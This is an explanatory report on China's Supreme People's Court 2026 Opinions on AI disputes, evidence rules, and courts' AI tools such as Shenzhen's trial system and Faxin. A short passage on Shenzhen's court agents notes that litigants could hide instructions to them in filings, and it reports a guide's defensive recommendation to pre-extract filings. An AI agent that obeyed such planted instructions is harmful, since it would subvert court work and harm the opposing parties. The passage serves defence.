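# AI in Chinese Court Proceedings and the Rules on AI Evidence after September 2026

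## What the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026, and what force it has

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, issued the *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* (the 2026 Opinions), which took effect the same day. Their 24 articles set out how Chinese courts should decide cases involving AI. In addition to deciding cases, the SPC writes general rules and guidance, such as the 2026 Opinions, for all lower courts.

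China has no general statute on AI. Its regulators have written many rules for the companies that build and run AI systems, covering matters such as algorithm filing, security assessments and the labelling of synthetic content. The lawyer Zhao points out in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that those rules serve a different purpose from guidance on how to decide a lawsuit. Judges had to work from general statutes, and they did not always agree. One court held that an AI provider owed nothing for a "hallucination", meaning false content that an AI model presents as fact. Another held a provider liable after its system generated a made-up criminal offence. Both rulings drew wide public attention, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in the court system's own newspaper, 人民法院报 (People's Court Daily).

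### The five parts

The court's official release, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), describes the document's structure. Articles 1 and 2 state the guiding ideas and three principles, which are to put people first, support innovation, and maintain a minimum standard of safety. Articles 3 to 11 cover civil wrongs, from face-swapped videos and the exposure of private data to accidents with self-driving cars. Under Article 3, a claimant must normally show that the defendant was at fault. Articles 12 to 16 deal with intellectual property, Articles 17 to 20 with procedure and punishment, and Articles 21 to 24 with mediation, guidance to lower courts, and cooperation with other agencies and with foreign courts.

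Articles 17 to 20 matter most for how a lawsuit is run. Article 17 concerns how a court finds technical facts and whom it should call on for help. The group also covers the examination of evidence, the checking and disclosure of court papers that litigants write with AI, and penalties for forged evidence and invented lawsuits. Article 12, on copyright, divides responsibility between the copyright owner and the AI developer for proving where a disputed output came from. *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a separate Supreme People's Court text, covers judges' own use of AI tools.

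### Policy document or judicial interpretation

The SPC has two main instruments for telling lower courts how to read a statute. The more formal is the judicial interpretation (*sifa jieshi*). Under the SPC's 2007 rules on interpretation work, an interpretation must pass the court's adjudication committee, has legal force, and can serve as a legal basis for a judgment. The other is the judicial policy document, usually titled "opinions" (*yijian*), which guides judges in applying existing law and makes no new law. The 2026 Opinions are a policy document, as shown by the prefix 法发 in their number, 法发〔2026〕10号. An interpretation would carry the prefix 法释.

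Sun Haoliang, a law professor writing in 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026), describes the result as a translation of old rules into new settings. The statutes on contracts, torts, copyright and personal information are unchanged, and the SPC explains how they apply when the defendant's product is a language model.

Susan Finder, who writes the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026), offers a practical reason why the SPC issued a policy document rather than an interpretation, which is the stronger form. The SPC intends interpretations to stay in place for a long time, so it often drafts them slowly, and she suggests that a policy document suited this subject better. Finder is an informed outsider, but the court's public remarks fit her explanation. In March 2026, Li Jian, the judge who heads the SPC's intellectual property division, was promoting a cautious, case-by-case approach, as reported in MLex's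 *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026). The official release also describes some questions as too unsettled to answer yet, and an interpretation that left them open would have been awkward to keep in place for long.

The form of the 2026 Opinions limits how a judgment may use them. The SPC's 2009 rules on citation confine the legal basis of a civil judgment to statutes, legislative and judicial interpretations, and certain regulations. Judges may still draw on other official documents when giving reasons, and the SPC's 2018 guidance on judgment writing expressly includes the SPC's own documents on trial work that are not judicial interpretations. In 2019 the SPC likewise said that judges could reason from its influential minutes on civil and commercial trials but could not cite them as the basis of a ruling. Under these general rules, a judge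 who orders an AI developer to pay damages should cite the Copyright Law as the basis for the order, and may mention Article 12 of the 2026 Opinions when explaining why the developer's evidence fell short.

Lower courts still have good reason to follow the text. A basic-level judge's ruling can be appealed to an intermediate court, and in some cases can go to a high court or the SPC for retrial, where the judges can refer to the same 24 articles. If a judge ignores Article 3 and holds a software provider liable without finding fault, an appeal court might well overturn the ruling for misreading Article 1165 of the Civil Code, because the SPC has now announced how it reads that article. The court would not overturn the ruling for disobeying a policy document. This is roughly what Zhao means by the document's "significant practical authority".

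The SPC also has ways to add detail later. The People's Court Case Database, open to the public since 2024, holds cases that the SPC has reviewed. Judges must search it when they hear a case, and they may borrow the reasoning of a similar decision but not cite it as a legal basis. Article 22 of the 2026 Opinions tells courts to make full use of the database. On the Court Answers Platform, an internal service dating from 2023, judges submit legal questions and more senior judges answer them. 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) explains that higher courts can also take over a case from below when large interests are at stake, when the ruling would set a rule, or when courts need a common standard.

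A database case has more authority than most of the "typical cases" that Chinese courts publish as teaching examples. In a discussion of eight AI cases that the Beijing Internet Court released in September 2025, the National Law Review notes that such cases do not bind other courts and may have limited authority unless the SPC itself has designated them.

### How the court drafted it

The SPC set up a drafting group in 2025. In the Supreme People's Court Monitor, Finder infers that senior staff of the Research Office led the group, with a large contribution from the Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property. Finder bases this on who appeared at the September press conference and whose names are on the drafters' commentary. The Research Office took the lead because the subject extended well beyond intellectual property.

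The group first read China's policies and laws on AI, sorted through the questions judges most often asked about AI on the Court Answers Platform, extracted the rules from relevant cases in the Case Database, and studied foreign legislation and rulings. It then sought comments from local courts, companies, scholars and government departments. It did not consult the general public, and Finder describes this as normal for documents of this type. Finder thinks the propaganda, internet, industry, market and intellectual property authorities probably knew of the draft and commented on it, since they sit with the SPC on a body that coordinates intellectual property policy, but no published list of the departments consulted confirms this.

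The project became public in spring 2026. *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026) reports that, at a press conference on 20 April, SPC vice-president Tao Kaiyuan said courts had concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, 25.6 percent more than the year before. The figure indicates growing demand for guidance, but it is not a count of AI cases, because data disputes are only a related category. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on law and AI at Tsinghua University, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the most heated argument during drafting was over whether rules would hold back the technology and the industry.

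The draft then went to the adjudication committee, the SPC's highest decision-making body on trial matters. Some policy documents go to the court's Party Group instead; Finder presumes that this one went to the committee because it deals with substantive law. The committee also approves judicial interpretations, but its approval of the 2026 Opinions did not make them a judicial interpretation.

Committee members went through the text word by word, and the court newspaper 人民法院报 records several changes. They had the drafters extend Article 4 to cover AI "resurrections" of the dead, in which someone uses a dead person's face or voice without authority. They wanted a firmer statement on crime, which became Article 20. It refers judges to existing offences and creates no new ones. They added to Article 17 that a judge should explain to the parties what they need to prove and guide them to complete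 their evidence in good time. They also added that, on technical questions, the judge should make full use of lay assessors, forensic appraisers, expert assistants (specialists whom a party brings in) and technical investigators (specialists attached to the court). The drafters also merged scattered provisions on the examination of evidence.

The committee wanted courts to remain free to apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code to AI companies. Under that article, an online service that knows, or should know, that a user is infringing someone's rights and does nothing shares the liability, even if the victim has sent no notice. The drafters addressed this point in their published commentary on "understanding and application", not in a separate article, so a lawyer who reads only the 24 articles will miss it.

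### What the court left open

The text leaves open whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted, and how the law should treat a developer who trains a model on other people's works without permission. According to the reporter 孟 (2026), in *最高法发布重要《意见》*, Li Jian told the press conference that views on both questions had differed widely and that understanding needed to deepen. The drafters plan to guide lower courts through reference cases and replies on the Court Answers Platform, and to write a rule once there is enough experience. The committee endorsed this plan.

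Article 12 requires a developer who denies infringement to produce evidence about where the training data came from and how training proceeded, but the SPC has not decided whether unlicensed training is itself unlawful. Records that help a developer defeat a claim over one output could therefore support a claim over the training itself. Developers will have to decide what to disclose without knowing how courts will treat unlicensed training.

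Other matters have only loose rules. 方 (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, complains in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* that the standard for finding fault and the limits of exemption for open-source and closed-source models remain hard to apply. The complaint is fair on fault, because Article 3 lists factors such as the system's autonomy, its transparency and the technical feasibility of prevention without ranking them.

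### How a Chinese civil court handles evidence

The AI provisions are based on ordinary rules of evidence. To illustrate those rules, suppose Ms Lin says she lent Mr Wu 50,000 yuan and he never paid it back, while Mr Wu says he owes nothing.

The Civil Procedure Law recognises eight kinds of evidence. In Lin's case they might look like this:

| Kind of evidence | Example in the loan dispute |
|---|---|
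| Statements of the parties | Lin's and Wu's own accounts to the judge |
| Documentary evidence | An IOU with Wu's signature |
| Physical evidence | A watch that Wu left with Lin as security |
| Audiovisual material | An old-fashioned tape of Wu asking for more time |
| Electronic data | Chat messages and the record of a mobile payment |
| Witness testimony | A friend who saw Lin hand over cash |
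| Appraisal opinions | A handwriting expert's report on the signature |
| Inspection records | The court's notes on examining a shop that the loan paid for |

The rules for electronic data apply to recordings stored on a phone or other electronic medium, which leaves little in the audiovisual category. The list has no separate category for AI output, so a chatbot transcript or an AI-generated picture will usually be treated as electronic data.

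Each item then has to pass three tests. Authenticity means that the item is what Lin says it is, for example that Wu signed the IOU or that the messages on her phone match those on his. Legality concerns how she got it. If she broke into Wu's flat to copy his account book, the court can refuse the copy, because the rules bar evidence that a party obtained by seriously infringing another person's rights, breaking a legal prohibition or gravely offending public morals. Relevance means that the item bears on a disputed fact. A genuine message from Wu saying "thanks for the money" would fail this test if it was about a birthday present.

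The parties argue about these tests in a stage called *zhizheng*, usually translated as "cross-examination", though it covers much more than questioning witnesses. Lin presents an item, and Wu says whether he accepts it as authentic, lawful and relevant, and how much he thinks it proves. Then Wu presents his evidence and Lin responds. The court cannot base its findings on evidence that the parties have had no chance to challenge in this way, but items they both accepted before the hearing do not need to go through this stage again.

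The burden of proof determines who loses when the facts stay unclear. Under the Civil Procedure Law, a party must provide evidence for its own claims. Under the SPC's interpretation of that law, whoever asserts a legal relationship must prove the facts that created it, and whoever says it has changed or ended must prove the facts that changed or ended it. Lin therefore has to prove the loan. If Wu says he repaid it, he has to prove the repayment.

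The burden of producing evidence can shift between the parties while the risk of losing stays with one of them. Suppose Lin has no IOU, only a bank record of a transfer to Wu, and Wu says the transfer repaid an older debt she owed him. The SPC's rules on private lending require Wu to produce evidence of that debt. If he does, Lin must produce further evidence that the transfer was a loan, and she loses if the judge still cannot tell.

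The usual standard of proof is a high degree of likelihood. Lin must prove the loan to that standard, while Wu only has to leave real doubt about whether it existed. Fraud, duress and malicious collusion must be proved to a higher standard, the exclusion of reasonable doubt.

Sometimes another person or company holds the decisive evidence. Lin can ask the court to collect bank records she cannot get herself. If Wu has the only copy of their contract and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court may accept Lin's claim that its contents would hurt him. The newspaper commentator 程 (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, praises a rule of this kind in the 2026 Opinions as a way to obtain data that carmakers and platforms do not share. The principle was already in the SPC's general evidence rules, so its inclusion supports the view that the Opinions apply existing law to new kinds of defendants.

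Finally, the judge weighs all the evidence together, using logic and everyday experience, and must give reasons for accepting or rejecting any of it. Some evidence cannot support a finding alone, including a party's own statement, a copy that nobody can check against the original, and electronic data that leaves doubts. A suspicious screenshot of Wu's promise to repay would not win the case for Lin by itself, but it probably would if Lin also had a record of a transfer of exactly 50,000 yuan that afternoon and a later voice message in which Wu asks for another month.

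### Civil cases, and the rules for criminal ones

人民法院报 describes the 2026 Opinions as mainly about civil disputes, and their preamble supports that description. It names eight statutes, including the Civil Code and the Civil Procedure Law but not the Criminal Procedure Law, and then refers generally to other relevant laws. The Opinions extend slightly beyond private lawsuits. Their intellectual property part covers the grant and validity of patents, which Chinese courts review in administrative suits against the patent authority, and Article 20 deals with crime.

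However, Article 20 concerns the punishment of offences and does not replace the rules for proving them. China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, according to a survey of the field by University of Oxford researchers, and the existing criminal procedure rules apply. The main ones are the Criminal Procedure Law, the SPC's interpretation of it, and a set of 2016 rules on electronic data that the SPC issued jointly with the national prosecutors' office and the police ministry. Criminal procedure has its own list of evidence, which includes victims' statements and defendants' confessions. In a public prosecution, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

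Both sets of rules can apply to the same forgery. If Lin used an image generator to forge Wu's IOU, the civil judge could reject the document and fine or detain her under Article 114 of the Civil Procedure Law. *最高法答南都：依法惩治利用AI虚假诉讼及伪造证据行为* (刘, 2026) reports that SPC official Si Yanli cited this provision. For a criminal conviction, a prosecutor would have to prove the forgery again, under the criminal rules and to the criminal standard.

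## The AI tools Chinese courts already use

"Smart court" (*zhihui fayuan*) is the official name for China's programme to digitise and automate the work of its courts. It includes ordinary websites for filing claims and language models that draft judgments. The SPC sets the policy, but until recently local courts bought or built much of the software themselves, so a judge's tools still depend on where she works.

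### From office computers to language models

In October 1999, the SPC's first five-year reform outline told courts to computerise their trial records, files and statistics. A plan for a national court network followed in 2002. In *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, Ji (2021) thinks the SPC was responding to a shortage of qualified judges and money, to corruption, and to law that varied from one court to the next.

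Sentencing software became widely known in 2006, when the Zichuan District Court in Shandong province began using a program it had developed with a technology company. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, part of a University of Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, calls this the first attempt of its kind. However, Ji describes an expert system from Wuhan University, begun in 1993, that also had a sentencing function. More than 100 courts, prosecutors' offices and law firms adopted it. Programs of that generation applied rules that people had written. The Zichuan court had compiled detailed sentencing rules for common crimes, and its president defended the software by arguing that judges in a rural, mountainous area were often poorly trained and abused their discretion.

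China made smart courts part of its national information technology strategy in 2016, and the first internet court opened in Hangzhou a year later. In the second half of 2023, the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court tried using generative AI to draft rulings on loans, labour disputes and tenancies, according to Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings*. Shenzhen launched a much broader system in June 2024, and the SPC presented its own legal language model, Faxin, that November.

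### Why the courts wanted them

A staffing reform that began in 2014 cut the number of people allowed to decide cases. Courts had about 212,000 judges before the reform, and by 2017 they had appointed only about 120,000 under the new quota. The loss of working judges was smaller than the difference between those figures, because many of the judges who weren't appointed had held the title while doing office jobs, and some stayed on as judges' assistants.

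Meanwhile, Chinese courts took in 37.486 million cases in 2025, 10.8 percent more than in 2024, according to the SPC's annual report to the national legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). That is roughly 300 for each judge, if the number of judges has stayed near 120,000. The published total for 2023 was higher, at 45.6 million, but it is not comparable because the SPC now leaves out disputes that mediators settle early. Loan contract cases were the largest group of civil cases, with 4.79 million concluded at first instance. Such cases, like Ms Lin's claim against Mr Wu, are good candidates for automation because they tend to raise the same questions and depend on the same kinds of document.

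Shenzhen had 1,173 judges in 2024 to handle more than 700,000 cases a year, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. William Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that they handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 261 more than the average for Guangdong province.

Zheng Xi (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, argues that courts in this position cannot hire many more people, so they can only shorten their procedures or turn to technology. Few courts can write the software themselves, so they rely on companies. iFlytek, a speech-recognition and AI firm that supplies many of them, earned 728 million yuan in 2023 from its business with courts, police and other legal authorities.

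The SPC also wants to watch its judges more closely. Its 2026 report discusses technology in a chapter on supervision and discipline, titled "Regulating the Exercise of Judicial Power" in Zhu and Finder's translation (*2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, 2026). In 2025 court presidents and division heads reviewed 14.163 million cases. The courts also reported catching 995 local staff and nine SPC staff who broke rules or laws by abusing their power over trials or enforcement. Software can search millions of files for irregularities, far more than a court president could read.

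Judges have their own reason to accept tools that promote uniform rulings. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025) notes that judges are evaluated partly on how often higher courts amend or reverse their decisions. Seeing how other courts have answered a question can therefore protect a judge's record.

### From filing to hearing

Ms Lin would encounter the first tool when she files her claim by uploading her complaint, identity document and evidence through a court website or phone app. Software checks the upload against the filing requirements and marks any gaps for the court officer who decides whether to accept the case. Shenzhen began testing a module for this in January 2024. It has since helped check more than 1.3 million applications, according to *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report on the Shenzhen courts' white paper.

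The internet courts have gone furthest in moving procedure online. Hangzhou's opened in August 2017, and Beijing's and Guangzhou's in 2018. They hear disputes that arise online, such as those over internet shopping and online copyright, and since November 2025 their jurisdiction has included cases about data and personal information. Every step from filing to judgment can take place online, and evidence is submitted as digital files, some of them registered on a blockchain. In 2023 the three courts handled 70,635 cases and held 99.71 percent of their hearings remotely, according to CGTN's *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age* (2025). Their cases are a tiny share of the national caseload, but 2021 SPC rules opened online litigation to courts generally.

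At hearings, speech-recognition software transcribes what is said and labels each speaker. The judge and the parties see a running transcript, which the clerk corrects instead of typing everything. According to Best Practice AI, a database of AI projects, the Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate People's Court adopted an iFlytek system in 2019 that could also display material on the courtroom screen when someone asked for it aloud. The intermediate court in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, is testing live translation for litigants from ethnic minorities, who have a constitutional right to use their own languages in court. China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025) gives a shortage of minority judges as one reason for the project. Zheng Xi reports that about 5,000 courtrooms supplied by one company, Thunisoft, produce more than 20,000 hours of audio and video a day.

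The transcript is added to an electronic file that already holds the complaint, the defence and the evidence. Text-recognition software makes scanned pages searchable, and other programs sort the documents and extract names, dates and sums. The judge receives an indexed file with a summary. Faxin Zhitui, a tool at the Inner Mongolia High People's Court, also lists other lawsuits involving the same people. In Ms Lin's case, it might show that five more lenders are suing Mr Wu, or that Ms Lin has sued a dozen borrowers, which may mean she is running an unlicensed lending business.

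### Similar cases, warnings and sentencing suggestions

Similar-case software takes the facts and disputed issues from the file, compares them with past judgments, and gives the judge a list of the closest matches, often with the relevant statutes. At one branch of the Xinjiang High People's Court, judges can enter their own search terms on a desktop site, let a phone app pick terms from a document, or search from inside their word processor. SPC guidance from 2020 requires a search in certain cases, including those where the law gives no clear rule.

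A deviation warning is harder for a judge to dismiss than a list of similar cases, which the judge is free to ignore. At the Jiangsu High People's Court, software predicts a sentence from the case file and compares it with the judge's actual sentence. If the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, the system issues a warning. In a hypothetical theft case with a threshold of 30 percent, a sentence of 18 months would trigger a warning if the software had predicted 12, because it is 50 percent longer. Zheng Xi points out that in many courts such a warning also alerts the court's leaders to the case. The judge then has to consider how to explain the sentence to a superior as well as to the defendant.

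Shanghai's warnings also cover procedure. A procurement paper for the city's "digital court" supervision system calls for checks on whether a ruling that freezes assets before a lawsuit cites the correct articles, and whether judges follow the rules when they move an administrative case from the simplified to the ordinary procedure. The checks run from filing to enforcement and also cover signs of corruption.

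Sentencing software suggests a sentence before the judge decides, and she may disregard the suggestion. In a drunk-driving case, she selects factors from a list, such as the driver's blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software displays the average sentence in similar past cases. Unlike the output of expert systems that apply written rules, this average reflects what courts have actually done, whether or not they followed the rules.

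### Shanghai's 206 System

The 206 System combines several of these tools for criminal cases, and police and prosecutors use it before a case reaches a judge. Its name refers to 6 February 2017, when the Communist Party's central commission on legal affairs assigned the Shanghai High People's Court to build it. The court worked with iFlytek. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, more than 400 officials from courts, prosecutors' offices and the police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards the software should apply.

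The first function is to check the evidence for gaps. For each type of crime covered, the officials listed what the file must contain, and the software flags anything missing. For a theft, the list might include a valuation of the stolen goods, and the software would flag its absence while the police could still obtain one. Official reports traced wrongly decided cases to weak or illegal evidence, poor examination of evidence, and differences between the officials who handled them. A common list most directly addresses those differences.

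The software's list of required items can expose an omission, but a false witness statement with the right form, date and signature could still pass. A Shanghai police officer therefore overstated the case in 2019 when telling the press that the software made it impossible for police to fabricate or omit evidence.

The second function is prediction. The developers trained the system on past judgments. It extracts the statutory punishment range, the starting point, the final sentence, and the circumstances that raised or lowered the sentence. For a new case, it uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. According to *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026), the prosecutor receives similar cases, a suggestion on whether to detain the suspect, and a likely sentence.

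Prosecutors can use that prediction in bargaining. About 87 percent of Chinese criminal cases go through a plea-leniency procedure, which gives the accused a lighter sentence for admitting guilt. Wu and Lin give the example of a prosecutor who tells a defendant that the system predicts three to five years and offers to recommend the lower end for a guilty plea. They found that the defence can neither use the system nor contest how it works. Often the defence does not know that the prosecutor has consulted it. The prediction may therefore influence a defendant's decision to plead guilty without any lawyer or judge having tested it.

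The system is now in its fourth version, and Wu and Lin say Shanghai is expected to use it in all criminal cases. Judicial bodies in Anhui, Guizhou, Henan and several other provinces have adopted similar iFlytek systems.

### The Shenzhen trial system

Shanghai's later "digital court" programme first focused on catching errors. 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) contrasts this with Suzhou, which built its tools around the standard elements of each type of case, and with Shenzhen, where a language model assists at every stage. Shanghai has since moved towards helping judges handle cases as well. A procurement paper for the programme's second phase specifies tools for this alongside tools that check for errors.

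The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began its project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company. Eleven judges worked on it full time. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has studied the system since 2024, compares their role to that of product managers. The team divided a judge's work into five stages and 85 steps, and considered what software could do at each step. The developers further trained an existing Chinese language model on laws, judicial interpretations, judgments, legal scholarship and answers from the Court Answers Platform. The training data totalled about two trillion Chinese characters at launch. The system went live for civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024, and later for administrative and criminal cases.

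If Ms Lin sued in Shenzhen, the system would first extract the parties, dates, sums and evidence from the file and give the judge a list of key facts to check. Before the hearing, it would identify the disputed issue and suggest questions for both sides. Here the issue is whether the 50,000 yuan was a loan or the repayment of an older debt. During the hearing, it would compare the parties' statements and point out contradictions. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, described a complex loan case in which the software found inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates, and she questioned the parties about them. Newsgd reports that she settled the long-running dispute in one hearing.

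In the Shenzhen court, the judge decides who wins after the hearing, then a large language model drafts the reasoning and the judge revises it. *How do judges use large language models?* (2024), a case study of the court, describes this sequence and predicts that it will last. Other courts automate drafting too. In a dispute about a property manager's duty of safety, a judge in Kunshan, Jiangsu, produced more than 70 percent of her draft with one click, according to CGTN. She found the reasoning satisfactory but still had to improve the language.

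To reduce hallucinations, the Shenzhen model retrieves legal texts from an approved database before it writes, and the judge can trace citations to their source. The model runs on a closed network and logs each operation.

In 2026 the court added agents, programs that plan their own steps towards a goal. Some carry out calculations and analysis for particular types of case, while others track deadlines and prepare procedural documents once the judge confirms. Agents also create a new risk, because a litigant could hide instructions to them in a court filing. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a guide that the court produced with three research institutions, therefore recommends that agents should not normally take raw court papers as input and that other software should first extract the relevant information into a structured form.

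By 31 August 2026 the system had assisted in more than 700,000 cases. Judges had used it to go through 609,000 case files and draft 678,000 documents, but had used it in only 269,000 hearings. This suggests they find it more useful for paperwork than in the courtroom. The number of cases per judge rose by 249 in 2025, though the white paper also attributes the increase to changes in management and specialisation.

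Shenzhen's system covers more than 90 percent of case types. The city's courts describe it as the first of its kind in the world, but that is true only of its breadth, because Suzhou had already used generative AI to draft rulings.

### Faxin and the national platform

The SPC now has two national projects of its own. Faxin is a language model for legal work, and "One Network" (*yi zhang wang*) is a single computer system on which all Chinese courts are to handle their cases.

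The People's Court Press, the SPC's publisher, presented the AI model Faxin on 15 November 2024. China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024) reports that Faxin draws on 320 million items of legal data, and Practice Source's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* gives their total length as 3.67 trillion Chinese characters. Sprick (2026), in *AI for China's Courts*, lists four data sources: the public database of judgments, the People's Court Case Database, the publisher's own legal library, and the Court Answers Platform. A Tsinghua University laboratory and Modelbest, a company that grew out of the university, did the technical work. Judges can give Faxin a question or a set of case documents and receive search results, a summary or a draft. The SPC also intends it to answer the public's legal questions. According to promotional material,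 the publisher's content reviews keep the model to "a correct political orientation".

Before One Network, courts in different regions had built separate systems that did not share data, so a litigant with cases in two provinces had to use both. The new platform provides filing, mediation, trial, enforcement and complaints through a single portal. In Hunan, the share of first-instance civil cases filed online rose by 15 percentage points after the platform's pilot began, according to the SPC's 2026 report. The platform also gives the SPC live data from courts across the country. It can collect all of one party's lawsuits nationwide, which helps judges spot false litigation (lawsuits built on invented facts).

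The SPC has built the Shenzhen system's functions into One Network. In September 2026, 23 intermediate and basic-level courts in 11 provinces were testing them, according to *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a report by the Guizhou television channel 百姓关注. China has about 3,500 courts, so fewer than 1% took part. The SPC plans to expand the test, eventually to the whole country. It still described the AI application as a pilot in *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), published on 20 November. It was also consulting lawyers, scholars and government departments on new opinions about AI-assisted trials, to add to the 2022 Opinions on the courts' own use of AI.

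Older tools are far more common. Sprick cites a 2023 official report in which more than 97 percent of courts had automatic case recommendation and 91 percent had sentencing tools. The report's figure for generative AI is 98 percent, which is hard to believe if it refers to language models like Shenzhen's, which the SPC was still testing in a few courts three years later. The 98 percent probably includes simpler software that fills in standard documents from templates.

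Liu expects the national rollout to be expensive. Many judges in Shenzhen resisted the system at first because they had to learn a new way of working, but most changed their minds after using it. Courts in central and western China often have lighter caseloads, so they need it less. Some would also have to finish digitising their files before a language model could work with them.

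## What a judge may and may not hand to an AI tool

The SPC set the main rules for the courts' own use of AI in its 2022 Opinions, dated 8 December, eight days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2022 Opinions list large pre-trained language models as a subject for research, but don't cover hallucinations or how a judge should check an AI-written draft. A judge who uses such drafts today has to work out her duties from the Opinions' 20 fairly general articles.

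The document is numbered 法发〔2022〕33号, with the same prefix as the 2026 Opinions. It is therefore also a policy document and gives litigants no new right to enforce.

### The judge decides and answers for the decision

The most important rule, in Article 5, is that AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output can serve only as a reference for the judge and the court leaders who supervise her. The power to judge stays with the trial organisation, meaning a single judge, a panel or the court's adjudication committee. The English version of the 2022 Opinions states that "all judicial accountability ultimately falls on the decision-maker".

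A single judge would probably hear Ms Lin's claim that Mr Wu owes her 50,000 yuan. If a language model misread the bank record and the judge copied the mistake into her ruling, the judge would be responsible for it and could not pass the blame to the software company or the court's technology office.

The reference-only rule also gives judges some protection. When software warns a court president that a sentence is far from the usual range, the president may look into the case but should not treat the warning as proof of an error.

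Article 5 also lets all users choose whether to accept help from AI and stop using it at any time. A judge can ignore the drafting tool and write the judgment herself. She must still search for similar cases when other SPC rules require it, because that duty does not depend on AI. She probably cannot switch off the deviation warnings, since the users of that tool are her superiors.

Litigants have a narrower choice. Mr Wu can stop using a court's chatbot whenever he likes. But he is not a user of the judge's drafting software, so on an ordinary reading of Article 5 he cannot insist that she work without it.

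### The other four principles

Article 3, on security and legality, bars courts from using AI products that break the law and requires them to protect state secrets, data and personal information. It doesn't mention public chatbots, but a judge who pasted Mr Wu's bank records into one would find that hard to defend. Shenzhen's trial system avoids this problem by running on a closed network.

Article 4, on fairness, requires that AI products be free of discrimination and that flaws in the data or the model not affect the trial or its result. It sets no test for compliance. A sentencing tool that averages past sentences will repeat any unfairness in them, and to comply, a court would have to devise its own way of detecting that unfairness. Courts must also give people in difficulty the help they need, and this could cover an elderly litigant who cannot use a filing app.

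Article 6, on transparency, requires courts to be able to show the "relevant responsible bodies" how a system collects data, interprets legal language, produces suggestions and interacts with users. They must do so in a way that those bodies can understand, test and verify. When a court starts using a tool, it must also explain the tool's functions, performance and limits in plain terms.

Older software that applies written rules can meet this standard fairly easily, but it is harder for language models to meet. In Shenzhen a judge can trace a citation back to its source, but she cannot tell from the source why the model's output favors one argument over another. Article 6 also leaves the examination to officials and does not require a judge to tell Ms Lin and Mr Wu that she used AI in their case.

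Article 7, on public order and morals, requires developers and courts to build the official "core socialist values" into every stage of a tool's life cycle and to have ways to control risks, respond to emergencies and establish who was responsible. Article 20 adds judicial AI ethics committees, ethics and compliance reviews, and security assessments. It does not specify who sits on the committees or whether they should publish their findings.

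### Targets and permitted uses

Article 2 sets two deadlines. By 2025, courts were to have "basically" completed a system of judicial AI that supports judges in all areas and noticeably reduces their routine work. By 2030, the system should offer high-level support at every stage of a case, reduce routine work much further, and serve as a model for others. The SPC also wants the public to have widely accepted its principles for judicial AI by then.

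The targets contain no figures, so nobody can say for certain whether the courts met the first one. Almost all courts already had older tools such as case recommendation, but the national platform was still piloting language models in late 2026.

Articles 8 to 11 list the uses that the SPC supports:

- **Handling cases:** guidance on evidence and its review, searches for laws and similar cases, help with decisions in all types of case, and the drafting and checking of documents.
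- **Routine work:** sorting files, filling in case details, separating simple cases from complex ones, suggesting addresses for service, transcribing hearings, tracing assets and archiving.
- **Management:** warnings about unusual rulings, checks on enforcement cases that courts closed without full payment, and searches for irregular or corrupt conduct.
- **Services to the public and government:** answers to legal questions, estimates of how a lawsuit might end, and early warnings of social risks.

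Article 12 encourages courts to look for further uses, so the list of uses is open-ended and the limits come from the principles. Article 8 covers both software that corrects a date in a judgment and software that drafts the reasoning, but it does not set a standard for how closely the judge must check either.

### What the 2026 Opinions change

The 2026 Opinions appear to change nothing about judges' own use of AI. The SPC's official release mentions no rule on it in its summary of the procedural articles (17 to 20). Those articles do place duties on judges. 人民法院报 explains one of them, the duty to help parties complete their evidence. But these duties concern disputes about AI, and a judge could fulfil them without using AI.

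Articles 21 to 24 also cover other matters. The same newspaper's summary of the procedural and institutional rules mentions public hearings as a way to educate the public, but no rule on court software. The summary could have left out a detail, but it is unlikely to have omitted a new duty on every judge in the country.

The 2022 Opinions still govern judges. Zhao lists "the use of AI in judicial proceedings" among the subjects of the 24 articles, and one part of Zhao's piece has the heading "AI enters the courtroom", but the rules that Zhao describes concern lawyers, litigants and the evaluation of AI-generated evidence. The SPC's plans support this reading, because in November 2026 the court was consulting on separate opinions about AI-assisted trials, to add to the 2022 text.

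| | 2022 Opinions | 2026 Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Courts, as builders and users of AI tools | Courts, as judges of disputes, with some duties for litigants |
| Subject | AI in the courts' own work | Disputes about AI, and litigants' use of it |
| Main duties | Keep decisions with judges, protect data, prevent bias, let users opt out | Apply existing law to AI and help parties complete their evidence; litigants must check AI-written papers |
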